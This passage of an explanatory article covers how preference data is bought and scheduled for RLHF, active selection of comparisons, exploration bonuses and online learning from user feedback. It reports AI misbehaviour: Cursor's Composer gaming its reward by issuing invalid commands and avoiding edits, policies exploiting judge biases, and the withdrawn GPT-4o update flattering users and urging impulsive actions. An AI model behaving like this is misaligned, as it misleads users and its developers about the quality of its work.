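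Developers also discard some of the labels they buy. Lambert expects them to discard more of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out the instructions. If a developer buys six equal batches and discards half of the first two, it loses a sixth of what it spent and pays 20% more for each usable label.

### What each round adds

Testing the new policy after each round also takes a fixed amount of labelling. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, each evaluation of one policy against another took 3,072 judgements, or about 52 hours of work at Scheurer and colleagues' pace. Running one after each of nine rounds would take about 27,600 judgements, equal to 14% of the 200,000 training labels. Running one after each of 3,125 updates would take 9.6 million.

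Developers can reduce this cost by having annotators compare the new policy's responses with the previous version's as part of normal labelling. Those comparisons both measure progress and train the next reward model. Full testing for a public release is more expensive, but only released versions need it.

Instructions and quality checks take staff time. Scheurer and colleagues reviewed candidates' written work by hand before choosing 31 annotators, and they kept revising the instructions during the project. On ten posts, 17 annotators agreed with the researchers' own judgments 81% of the time. Such a check takes about three hours of annotators' time, but someone also has to read the disagreements and decide whether the annotator or the instructions are at fault. Repeating the check each round costs money, but it catches mistakes before they affect the rest of the labels.

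Annotators may also have to wait while the next policy is trained and tested. A ninth of 200,000 comparisons is about 380 hours of work, which 31 people would finish in a day and a half. If training and testing take three days, the annotators are idle two-thirds of the time, unless the vendor has other work for them. They could keep labelling the old policy's responses while the new one trains. Those labels would be one version behind, but Tang and colleagues' results with mild shuffling suggest this may do little harm.

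The same problem arises at the scale of minutes when a policy updates every 64 labels. If 64 people each judge one pair, the average judgement takes about a minute, but some take seven minutes or longer. A system that waits for all of them leaves most people idle for most of each cycle. An asynchronous system would update whenever any 64 new labels had arrived, and the slow ones would go into a later batch. Some labels would then compare outputs from a policy a few small updates old, which should matter much less than being 25,600 labels behind.

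### Contracts and delivery

Vendors' schedules often determine how many rounds are possible. According to Lambert, vendors deliver preference data in weekly batches, typically over six weeks, and a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Developers have to book work in in-demand fields, such as mathematics and coding, weeks ahead. If a training run fails in the third week, the developer can't simply postpone the fourth delivery, because the vendor has already assigned its annotators elsewhere for later weeks.

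Lambert says the data should be visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week, but that this often goes wrong for inexperienced teams. These teams may have to keep collecting comparisons of responses from a model they no longer trust. The training and evaluation software needs to be ready before the first delivery, because labels that a team can't use promptly tend to go stale. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a final model.

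Weekly deliveries also limit the money lost to flawed instructions. If each of six deliveries costs about 83,000 dollars, a developer who finds a flaw in the instructions after the first one has lost at most that much. With a single delivery at the end, the flaw could spoil all 500,000 dollars of data. This is a reason to inspect the data often, though a quick trial run on each batch may reveal enough without fully retraining the policy.

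Interconnects gives similar reasons for the number of rounds at large developers. Vendors deliver labels in instalments, and small training runs show early whether a project is on track. It counts four rounds for Nvidia's Nemotron, slightly fewer than Meta ran for its Llama models. These counts are close to the number of weeks in the contract Lambert describes, so they may reflect how companies buy labels as much as how many rounds a model needs.

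### When an extra round pays for itself

An extra round is worth running if the labels it saves cost more than the round. A round with a fixed cost of $20,000 breaks even if it saves 20,000 labels at $1 each, or 2,000 at $10 each.

Nobody has measured how many labels each extra round saves with human annotators, so the following curve is only an assumption. Suppose that reaching a certain quality in $R$ rounds takes

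$$N(R) = 100{,}000\left(1 + \frac{1}{R}\right)$$

labels. One round needs 200,000, two need 150,000, and no number of rounds gets below 100,000. The second round saves 50,000 labels, the third about 16,700 and the tenth about 1,100. Leaving out the small cost of pooled retraining, the cheapest number of rounds is close to $\sqrt{100{,}000\,c/F}$.

| Price per label (dollars) | Fixed cost per round (dollars) | Cheapest number of rounds | Spent on labels (dollars) | Spent on rounds (dollars) |
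|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 2 | 150,000 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 7 | 1,143,000 | 140,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 22 | 1,045,000 | 44,000 |

More rounds are worthwhile when labels are expensive, and fewer when training or evaluation is. Because of the square root, a tenfold rise in the label price only roughly triples the best number of rounds. The developer doesn't have to hit that number exactly. In the third row, anything from five to ten rounds costs within 2% of the minimum.

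The first row could describe a very large policy that learns from simple comparisons. One reinforcement-learning run plus its tests might cost as much as all the labels, in which case a second round would lose money even if it saved a quarter of the labels. The third row is closer to a project that needs experts to judge long answers.

Thousands of updates make sense only if each one costs almost nothing. On the assumed curve, with labels at 10 dollars, the fixed cost of an update would have to fall to about 11 cents before 3,000 updates became the cheapest choice. A steeper curve would justify more updates, and the results of Asghari and colleagues are consistent with one. But the developer would still have to test the policy automatically and send each label straight from the annotator to the training system, which isn't possible when a vendor delivers labels weekly.

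## Can choosing which answers to compare cut the number of labels?

Frequent updates can also reduce the number of labels needed. A system that learns from each small batch can use what it has learned to choose the next comparisons, so annotators judge pairs whose outcome it can't yet predict. Researchers call this active preference learning.

Asghari and colleagues give an example of an uninformative comparison. One of their prompts asks for the sentiment of a comment about getting water from food, and two of the model's answers were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." An annotator's choice between these would be nearly random and give the reward model almost no information. Another pair was "positive" and "Neutral", which differ in meaning, so the choice is evidence about which reading people prefer.

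Comparing two very different answers can be a waste too. If hundreds of labels have already shown that people reject answers in the wrong language, one more only confirms it. The informative pairs therefore change as labels arrive. An offline schedule would require choosing all 200,000 comparisons before learning from any of them. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, found no discernible difference between random choice and their selection rules in the first batch of 128 labels, because the model ranking the pairs had not yet been trained on the judge's preferences. A clear difference appeared with the second batch on one of their two tasks, continuing film reviews.

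### Asking where 100 reward models disagree

In Asghari and colleagues' method, the policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 small neural networks, all built on one shared language model, then scores the responses. The ensemble adds well under 5% to the language model's parameters.

Each member of the ensemble has a part that keeps its random starting values and a part that training adjusts. The random parts differ, so the members begin with different scores for the same response. Training on labels brings their scores together on the kinds of response annotators have judged, but their scores still differ on other kinds.

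For every pair, each member's two scores give a probability that the annotator will prefer the first response, by the Bradley-Terry formula. The system calculates the variance of the 100 probabilities and sends the annotator the pair with the largest:

$$\arg\max_{Y,\,Y'}\; \mathrm{Var}_Z\big[\,p(Y \succ Y' \mid X, Z)\,\big]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ are the two responses, and $Z$ runs over the members of the ensemble.

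In this example with invented scores, an ensemble of three members scores the two pairs from the sentiment prompt. For the near-identical answers, the first response's score minus the second's is 0.1, 0 and −0.1 points for the three members. For "positive" against "Neutral", the differences are 2, 0.5 and −1.5 points.

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
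| "Positive." or "Positive sentiment." | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.0004 |
| "positive" or "Neutral" | 0.881 | 0.622 | 0.182 | 0.562 | 0.083 |

The squared distances from the mean, 0.319², 0.060² and 0.380², add up to 0.25, so the second variance is a third of that, or 0.083. This is about 200 times the first variance, so the system asks the annotator to compare "positive" and "Neutral". If the annotator picks "positive", the third member was badly wrong and gets a large correction. On the other pair, all three members predicted roughly 50%, so neither answer could show that one member was better than the others.

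The means are much closer together than the variances. A single reward model that predicted 50% and 56% would treat both pairs as near toss-ups, and its predictions wouldn't distinguish a real toss-up from a question it had not yet learned to answer. The variance across an ensemble's predictions can distinguish them. Choosing pairs by variance would also skip a pair on which every member predicted 95%, since the variance there is zero.

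The ensemble only selects which answers to compare. A separate network, built on the same model and trained on the same labels, produces the ordinary reward score.

### The tenfold saving and the thousandfold projection

This method matched offline training on 200,000 labels while using fewer than 20,000. Ordinary online training, which compared two of the sixteen responses picked at random, did less well, so choosing the pairs seems to have helped. But Asghari and colleagues don't say how many labels that choice saved by itself.

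They also project that a million labels would match offline training on a billion, a thousandfold gain. This is an extrapolation, since their largest runs used 200,000 labels. For each method, they fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels that would match $n$ selected ones:

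$$n_{\text{offline}} = a_{\text{offline}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{selected}}}\right)^{b_{\text{selected}}/b_{\text{offline}}}$$

The projection depends mostly on the ratio of the two exponents. The ratio has to be about 2.2 for the gain to rise from tenfold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million. From the same start, a ratio of 1.8 would give a gain of about 230 at a million labels, and a ratio of 2.6 would give about 5,200. Small errors in the measured win rates can shift the result substantially, because on a flat curve a small difference in win rate corresponds to a large difference in labels. For example, if the offline exponent were 0.1, raising the win rate from 70% to 71% would take 40% more labels.

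The offline curve also has to hold far beyond the data, since a billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the offline runs used. The formula assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100% throughout that range. But the win rate here is an average of preference probabilities, so it can approach 100% only if the gap in the annotator's scores keeps growing.

The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold gain is closer to a guess about the shape of two curves, and there is some evidence that such curves level off. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, the win rate appeared to flatten under every method they tried. They attributed this to the reward model's limited capacity. If selective training flattened first, the gain would stay far below 1,000. If offline training flattened first, at a lower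 level, no number of offline labels would match selective training, and the ratio would be meaningless.

The tenfold result comes from a single setting, with a simulated annotator, a 9-billion-parameter policy and single-turn prompts. Asghari and colleagues write that they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. The prompts also came from an internal collection, so another team could test the idea but would struggle to repeat the experiment.

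The method might also improve if it chose which prompts to label, because it takes them in random order and chooses only among responses. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) describes a rule that uses confidence intervals on the reward to find prompts worth labeling.

### What earlier selection rules saved

Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two to five times, which seems too low for at least one of the papers they cite. Dwaracherla and colleagues needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the level random pairs reached with 30,000. Their system never changed the language model, a small version of Gemini. The language model wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the system returned the one the learned reward model scored highest, so all the improvement came from the reward model.

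They also tested the variance rule that Asghari and colleagues later adopted. It did very well early on, then fell far behind a rule called double Thompson sampling. That rule picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the response that member scores highest. It then repeats this with other random members until it gets a different response to compare with the first. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best. The variance rule can use labels to measure exactly how bad a poor response is, which doesn't help find a good one.

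Another study suggests why the variance rule was later chosen despite this. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three selection rules on Reddit summaries while continuing to update the policy. The trained policy's quality improved faster with the variance rule than with double Thompson sampling, which tends to choose two responses of similarly high quality and so gives the policy only a weak signal to learn from. Quality improved fastest with the third rule, which chose one response by Thompson sampling and paired it with the response that made the outcome of the comparison most uncertain. The best rule therefore probably depends on whether the policy trains on the chosen pairs.

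Liu and colleagues report that their full method needed between a half and a fifth as many labels as online training with random pairs. This is a fairer estimate of what selection can add than the tenfold figure, because both methods updated the policy online. It still includes more than the effect of selection, because their method also trained the policy on extra pairs labelled by the ensemble, which improved the results further.

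Simpler rules replace the ensemble with the gap between two scores from a single model. Muldrew and colleagues chose the pairs with the *largest* predicted gap, where the model is most confident, because direct preference optimisation makes its biggest corrections where the model is confidently wrong. With GPT-4 as the judge and models of about 800 million parameters, this raised win rates by 1 to 6 points on average. On film reviews, selected pairs gave a win rate of 82% after 256 labels. Random pairs gave 76% after 256 labels and 84% after 512, which suggests that selection can reach a similar win rate with nearly half as many labels. By 768 labels, the lead had shrunk to two points.

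In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) started with 62,000 existing pairs of answers and looked up the label only when the model predicted a small gap between the two answers. For the other pairs, they trained the model on its own prediction. The resulting model used 32,000 labels and averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for ordinary training on all the labels.

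The saving is less impressive because ordinary training had already reached 58.60 with 35,700 labels, and the last 26,000 added almost nothing, however one chose them. When Ji and colleagues stopped using the model's own predictions as labels and kept only the selection, the average fell to about 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Most of the benefit therefore came from the model's predictions rather than from choosing better comparisons. Two near-identical answers also produce a small gap, so this rule would send "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." to an annotator.

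These simple rules may help larger models less. Liu and colleagues re-tested the largest-gap rule and found a big saving at 1 billion parameters but almost none at 6.9 billion. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain from a version that first picks the prompts where the policy's responses are least predictable. The tests covered four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with judges ranging from a small classifier to GPT-5. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

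Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs from the current policy are already varied and relevant enough to learn from. On harmlessness prompts, some runs of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with random pairs lost much of their accuracy on general benchmarks. Selection prevented these losses, which was the one benefit they found. They did not test ensemble disagreement, so their results count more against the substitutes that need less compute than against the method of Asghari and colleagues.

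| Work | Pair that the system asks about | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Largest ensemble disagreement | Offline training | More than tenfold |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Favourites of randomly picked ensemble members | Random pairs, fixed language model | About tenfold |
| Liu and colleagues | One such favourite and its most uncertain rival | Random pairs, online training | Two- to fivefold |
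| Muldrew and colleagues | Largest predicted gap | Random pairs, retraining after each batch | 1 to 6 points of win rate |
| Ji and colleagues | Small predicted gap; own predictions elsewhere | All 62,000 labels | About half the labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Largest predicted gap, on unpredictable prompts | Random pairs, online training | None consistently |

### Exploration bonuses

A selection rule can only choose among responses that the policy generates. If the policy generates the best answer to a prompt once in a million times, sixteen samples will almost never include it. Exploration bonuses change the training so that the policy generates less familiar responses. They follow the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which is to assume that an untried option is as good as the evidence allows, try it, and use the result to correct the estimate.

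In preference learning, the bonus goes into the fitting of the reward model:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \Big[\, \ell(r, \mathcal{D}) + \alpha \max_\pi J(\pi, r) \,\Big]$$

The first term measures how well the scores fit the labels collected so far. In the second, $J$ is the usual objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Among reward models that fit the labels about equally well, the formula favors the one under which the best policy would score highest. VPO, XPO and SELM use versions of this idea, which takes much less compute than training an ensemble. In tests by Liu and colleagues, though, XPO did only slightly better than random pairs at 1 billion parameters and worse at larger sizes.

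Two papers from 2025 offer explanations. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that with the ordinary KL penalty, the bonus in this formula doesn't change the resulting policies, because training can increase the bonus without exploring. For example, adding 10 to every response's score raises the second term but leaves the gaps between scores, and therefore the best policy, unchanged. When several other measures of distance replace the KL divergence, the bonus pushes the policy back towards what the reference model already writes most often.

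*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyses a version of VPO that subtracts the average reward of a fixed benchmark policy, so adding a constant to every reward no longer increases the bonus. The proof that the bonus has no effect leaves out this subtraction and may not apply to this version, but Li and Yan find a different fault in it.

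Their example has three possible responses. A has a reward of 1, while B and C have 0. If the benchmark policy always writes A, the bonus favours high estimates of how much better B and C are than A. VPO draws both responses in each comparison from the current policy. If A isn't in the first pair, no label corrects those estimates, and the policy goes on writing B and C almost exclusively. The annotator then keeps comparing B with C, which gives no information about how either compares with A. Li and Yan prove that with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays poor for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ comparisons, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the model allows and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. That is about 11,000 comparisons if $r_{\max}$ is ten times $\beta$, and over 240 million if it is twenty times $\beta$.

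Drawing one response from the reference model, as Li and Yan understand XPO and SELM to do, avoids this problem but creates another. If the reference model mostly writes poor responses, a good response and an excellent one will both beat it nearly every time, and the labels won't show which is better. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. Their guarantee for this method covers a problem without prompts, and its bound grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which makes it far too loose to use for a language model. Their advice about which responses to compare may still be sound.

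Li and colleagues instead correct the bonus to give a larger boost to responses the reference model rarely writes. They report that this generally beat training without a bonus, and that their best version also beat several earlier bonuses. But rarity is only a proxy for uncertainty. Nonsense is also rare, and a kind of response can be rare under the reference model even after annotators have judged thousands of examples.

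### What human annotators might change

Most of the evidence for active selection comes from model judges, partly because the experiments need so many judgements. Muldrew and colleagues say this makes human judges impractical. They compared four ways of choosing pairs on two tasks, with nine random seeds each, which took about 46,000 training labels and 295,000 test judgements in all.

Win rates from model judges may overstate how well a selection rule works. With the weakest judge that Oh and colleagues used, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. When a method reaches a high win rate with fewer labels, as in the tenfold result, the policy could just be learning to exploit the judge's biases sooner.

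The judges also differ in consistency. Liu and colleagues' main judge always gives the same answer to the same question, while Dwaracherla and colleagues' judge repeated its answer only about 62% of the time. Active selection saved labels with both, which is mildly encouraging for using it with people.

People may take longer to judge selected pairs than random ones. In another example from Asghari and colleagues, about a passage on a 1933 gold order, the least informative pair was two nearly identical sentences. The most informative pair was a long answer with bullet points and an answer that quoted the passage, and a careful annotator would have to read both. If selected comparisons took twice as long as random ones, cutting the number of labels tenfold would cut annotators' time fivefold.

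## What changes when users supply the feedback?

Unlike paid annotators, users of a released product give feedback while doing something else. Some of it is explicit, such as a thumbs-up. Often it is implicit, meaning that the developer infers an opinion from behaviour, such as whether a programmer accepts a suggested line of code or types over it. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) counts whether the user replied as one sign of a chatbot message's quality.

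User feedback costs the developer very little, and more arrives after every release. The interval between updates then depends mostly on how long it takes to train, test and release a new version.

### Updates within hours

Cursor, a code editor built around language models, has reported updating two of its models several times a day. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handled over 400 million requests a day, and that Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update. At that rate, 25 to 33 million requests would arrive in that time, although the model doesn't show a suggestion for every one.

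The users' choices serve directly as the reward. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has -0.15. Training therefore pushes the model to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depended on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

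This method needs fresh data more than most methods do. Training estimates which changes to the policy would raise the average reward, and the estimate is valid only if it is computed from suggestions that the current policy produced. Because Cursor used users' choices instead of a reward model, it had to release each new version and see which suggestions people accepted.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came from leaving out bad ones. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

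Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands over many steps. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and automatically tests it for regressions before release. In an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response delays fell by 10.3%.

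Jackson and colleagues justify the short cycle by arguing that the rewards are noisy even with fresh data, and that older data would increase the risk of overoptimisation. This fits the earlier evidence on distribution shift, but they don't compare a five-hour cycle with a daily or weekly one. They also don't say how many updates produced these gains, so we can't calculate the average gain per update.

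The time users take to react also limits how short the retraining cycle can be. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Feedback would then be less frequent but clearer, because users would be judging finished work.

### Updates over weeks and months

Meta's loop for character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger was much slower. *CharacterFlywheel* describes eight releases between August 2024 and April 2025, or roughly one a month. Trained annotators still supplied the main reward, partly by judging conversations taken from user traffic. Users' reactions played a smaller role, helping to choose which candidate answers to train on.

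Meta tested each version for seven days, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one. It measured engagement breadth, which is roughly how regularly people used the chatbots, and engagement depth, which is how much active users chatted. Seven of the eight versions improved both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth excludes people who didn't chat at all, so it could rise because light users had left. Breadth helps check for this. Neither metric measures whether the conversations were good for people.

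In one A/B test, Meta trained the same starting model on conversations from either the latest version's traffic or earlier versions. Recent conversations gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. This is good evidence from real users that recent data helps, but the test varied the prompts, not the age of the preference labels. A developer might get some of this benefit by refreshing the prompts every week and buying new labels less often.

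In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected feedback from users at Airbnb, who were 40 customer-support agents. While helping customers, the agents chose between two suggested replies, said whether they would use the reply, and marked which reference documents were relevant or missing. They labelled more than 5,000 cases. Each model update took weeks, compared with three months under Airbnb's previous process, which used separate annotation in spreadsheets.

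Labelling took each agent about an hour a day, based on about 11 cases a day and median times for the four labelling steps that add up to nearly six minutes per case. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that these agents remained about as productive as those who did no labelling. The labels were also more consistent with what the agents did. For preferences between replies, reviewers' agreement scores rose from 0.635 under the old process to 0.832.

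The updated system's helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713, and agents adopted its replies 4.5% more often. Training on labels from the old process raised the score to 0.691, so about 60% of the gain didn't require the live process. The test cases also came from the live process, which may favour the model trained on its labels. The pilot shows that Airbnb could update faster, but it doesn't compare frequent with infrequent updates.

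In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) ran one feedback loop with crowdworkers for several rounds. The crowdworkers described some of ten abstract shapes to an 8-billion-parameter model, which had to select the right ones over several turns. After each round, the original version of the model read the conversations and judged from the person's later messages whether each choice had been right, so nobody had to rate the choices. For example, "Not that one" counted against a choice, while moving on to the next shape counted in its favour.

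The best policy was trained only on choices that users seemed to approve of, pooled over all rounds. Its success rate rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds of about 330 games each, although progress stalled in the fourth and fifth. The full study, including all the variants Chen and colleagues tested, took four weeks and cost $11,180 for 7,230 games, about $1.55 each. The task was narrow and the first policy was poor, so a mature product is unlikely to improve this quickly.

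| Loop | Update interval | Feedback | Volume | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain, Cursor Tab | 1.5 to 2 hours | Suggestions accepted or rejected | Over 400 million requests a day | None described |
| Jackson and colleagues, Cursor Composer | As little as 5 hours | Users' responses to the agent's work | Billions of tokens per update | Automatic tests before release, A/B tests, monitoring |
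| *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta | About a month | Annotators' comparisons, with replies and thumbs-up as extra signals | Millions of user interactions, heavily filtered | Safety classifiers, adversarial testing, seven-day A/B tests |
| Zhao and colleagues, Airbnb | Weeks | Support agents' choices and notes | Over 5,000 cases | Review of labels by people and a language model |
| Chen and colleagues, shape game | Six rounds in a four-week study | Approval inferred from later messages | About 330 games per version and round | First policy released again as a control |

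### What users' reactions leave out

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do are not a random sample. Suppose an answer satisfies half of its readers, and they are three times as likely to rate it as the other half. Three-quarters of the ratings will then be positive. A developer could correct for this by counting each negative rating three times, but can't tell from the ratings alone how often each group stays silent.

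People who leave the product stop supplying data. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021) reports from pilot experiments that a poor starting system tends to frustrate users, who then give little useful feedback. The data may therefore underrepresent the people the model serves worst. Heavy users, in contrast, can be overrepresented. Meta limited each chatbot character to 3% of the training conversations, however popular it was.

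The timing of a rating can also be misleading. Meta found that users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Many ratings also came at the end of a conversation, where people exchange thanks and compliments, which taught the model to rate flattery highly. The balance of positive and negative ratings also varied by type of conversation, so a model could score well by, for instance, recognising romantic role-play without judging the quality of the reply.

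Meta concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. It used them only to help rank candidate answers, where the policy has less opportunity to exploit their errors. Zhao and colleagues made preferences safer by filtering them. Training on replies that support agents clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. When they kept only replies that the agents had also adopted, citation accuracy rose to 0.137 and helpfulness was 0.718. Agents probably check a reply more carefully when they have to send it to a customer than when they only have to say which reply they prefer.

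Politeness is a particular problem for systems that learn from ordinary conversation. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, simulated a 600-million-parameter shopping assistant that trained every night on the day's apparently successful purchases. A separate model judged whether each purchase had succeeded from the simulated customer's reaction. In three of five runs, that model mistook between one and three polite farewells for approval on the first night. One customer had thanked the assistant for trying and left with nothing. After training on these failures, the assistant almost stopped buying anything and never recovered.

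These runs had only 30 tasks a day, so a single mistake could do a lot of damage. A product with millions of users would average out a few misread messages, but not a general habit of thanking people for failed attempts. For two weeks, a stricter method of reading reactions, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, kept four of five new runs close to the results of training on true outcomes. But it accepted few lessons, and by day 60 those four runs had lost most of their gains.

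Even a perfect reader of user reactions can learn from them only what the user knows. Kongsilp also tested customer-service tasks in which the customer couldn't see whether the assistant had changed a booking or order correctly. The reader interpreted the reactions accurately, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which customers had thanked the assistant. Programmers can often check the code they receive by running it, but someone who asks for medical or financial advice may not learn for months, if ever, whether it was good.

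People learn how to phrase requests for a particular system, so success can rise between rounds even if the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues checked for this by redeploying their first policy in the final round. It succeeded in 33% of games, compared with 31% at the start, so the workers' experience explains very little of the rise to 82%. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) also separates user adaptation from model changes over 11 rounds, and attributes part of the improvement to the users.

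User conversations can also pass a model's habits on to its next version, because they contain the earlier version's replies and a language model tends to copy the style of the text before it. Meta removed all emojis from the text that its reward model scored, so adding them could not raise the policy's reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, so Meta had to clean up the conversations too.

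### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no results from training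 without the new reward, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

Before release, automatic evaluations looked fine, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release tests did not cover it. It therefore had to weigh the favourable results against a few testers' impressions, and it released the new version because of the results.

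A longer A/B test might not have changed that decision. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will score higher on a test of what they enjoy, and adding users will only make that result more precise. The ratings used in training and in the test shared the same fault. An independent measure of sycophancy, or taking the testers' doubts more seriously, could have exposed it.

OpenAI reversed the release fairly quickly, and the whole episode lasted about five days. The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI monitored the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

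OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That seems the right aim, but it is hard to combine with frequent updates because long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure.

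### Faster corrections and shorter tests

Jackson and colleagues argue that frequent releases help developers find errors in the reward. Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

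In both cases, the fault left users with unfinished work, and Cursor could observe the change in behaviour. The argument is weaker when users like the fault. Users of the sycophantic GPT-4o had little reason to complain in the A/B test, so a faster loop with the same reward might have made the model more flattering before anyone noticed.

Another advantage of frequent releases is that each one can contain fewer changes. OpenAI had released five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, a long interval by Cursor's standards, and each update combined many adjustments that had passed their tests separately. If OpenAI had released the adjustments one at a time, it might have seen which addition caused the problem, and it would have had less to undo.

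The main argument for retraining less often is that testing takes time. During a seven-day A/B test like Meta's, a developer with a five-hour cycle could release 33 new versions, so nobody would still be using the tested version when the result arrived. Automatic tests can finish within the cycle, but they catch only the problems that someone has thought to test for. In Kongsilp's simulation, the assistant's score fell overnight from about 13 out of 100 to between 0 and 3, which a short test before each morning's release would have caught. OpenAI's release process had no comparable test for sycophancy.

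Even an existing measurement may not help if the developer hasn't decided what result should stop a release. Meta's twelfth version had a reward-model win rate of 70.7% on user traffic, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. Its win rate on internal traffic was only 43.7%. Meta released it, and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two scores as a warning and tries to keep reward-model win rates below 65%. Later versions stayed within this limit and improved engagement again, although the limit is based on only a few releases.

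Smaller updates are also harder to test individually. By a common rule of thumb, an A/B test needs about

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of $\delta$ in a rate near $p$. For a rate of 50%, detecting a change of one percentage point takes 40,000 users per group. If ten small updates each contribute a tenth of a point, every one of them needs 4 million per group. A few users see too little difference to reveal a slow decline, and each version can pass a comparison with its immediate predecessor while the model gets steadily worse.

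Chen and colleagues warn that malicious users could reward harmful answers, and retraining within hours leaves little time to examine suspicious data. A developer could still update an experimental version every few hours, offer it to a small share of users, and release it widely only after a longer test.

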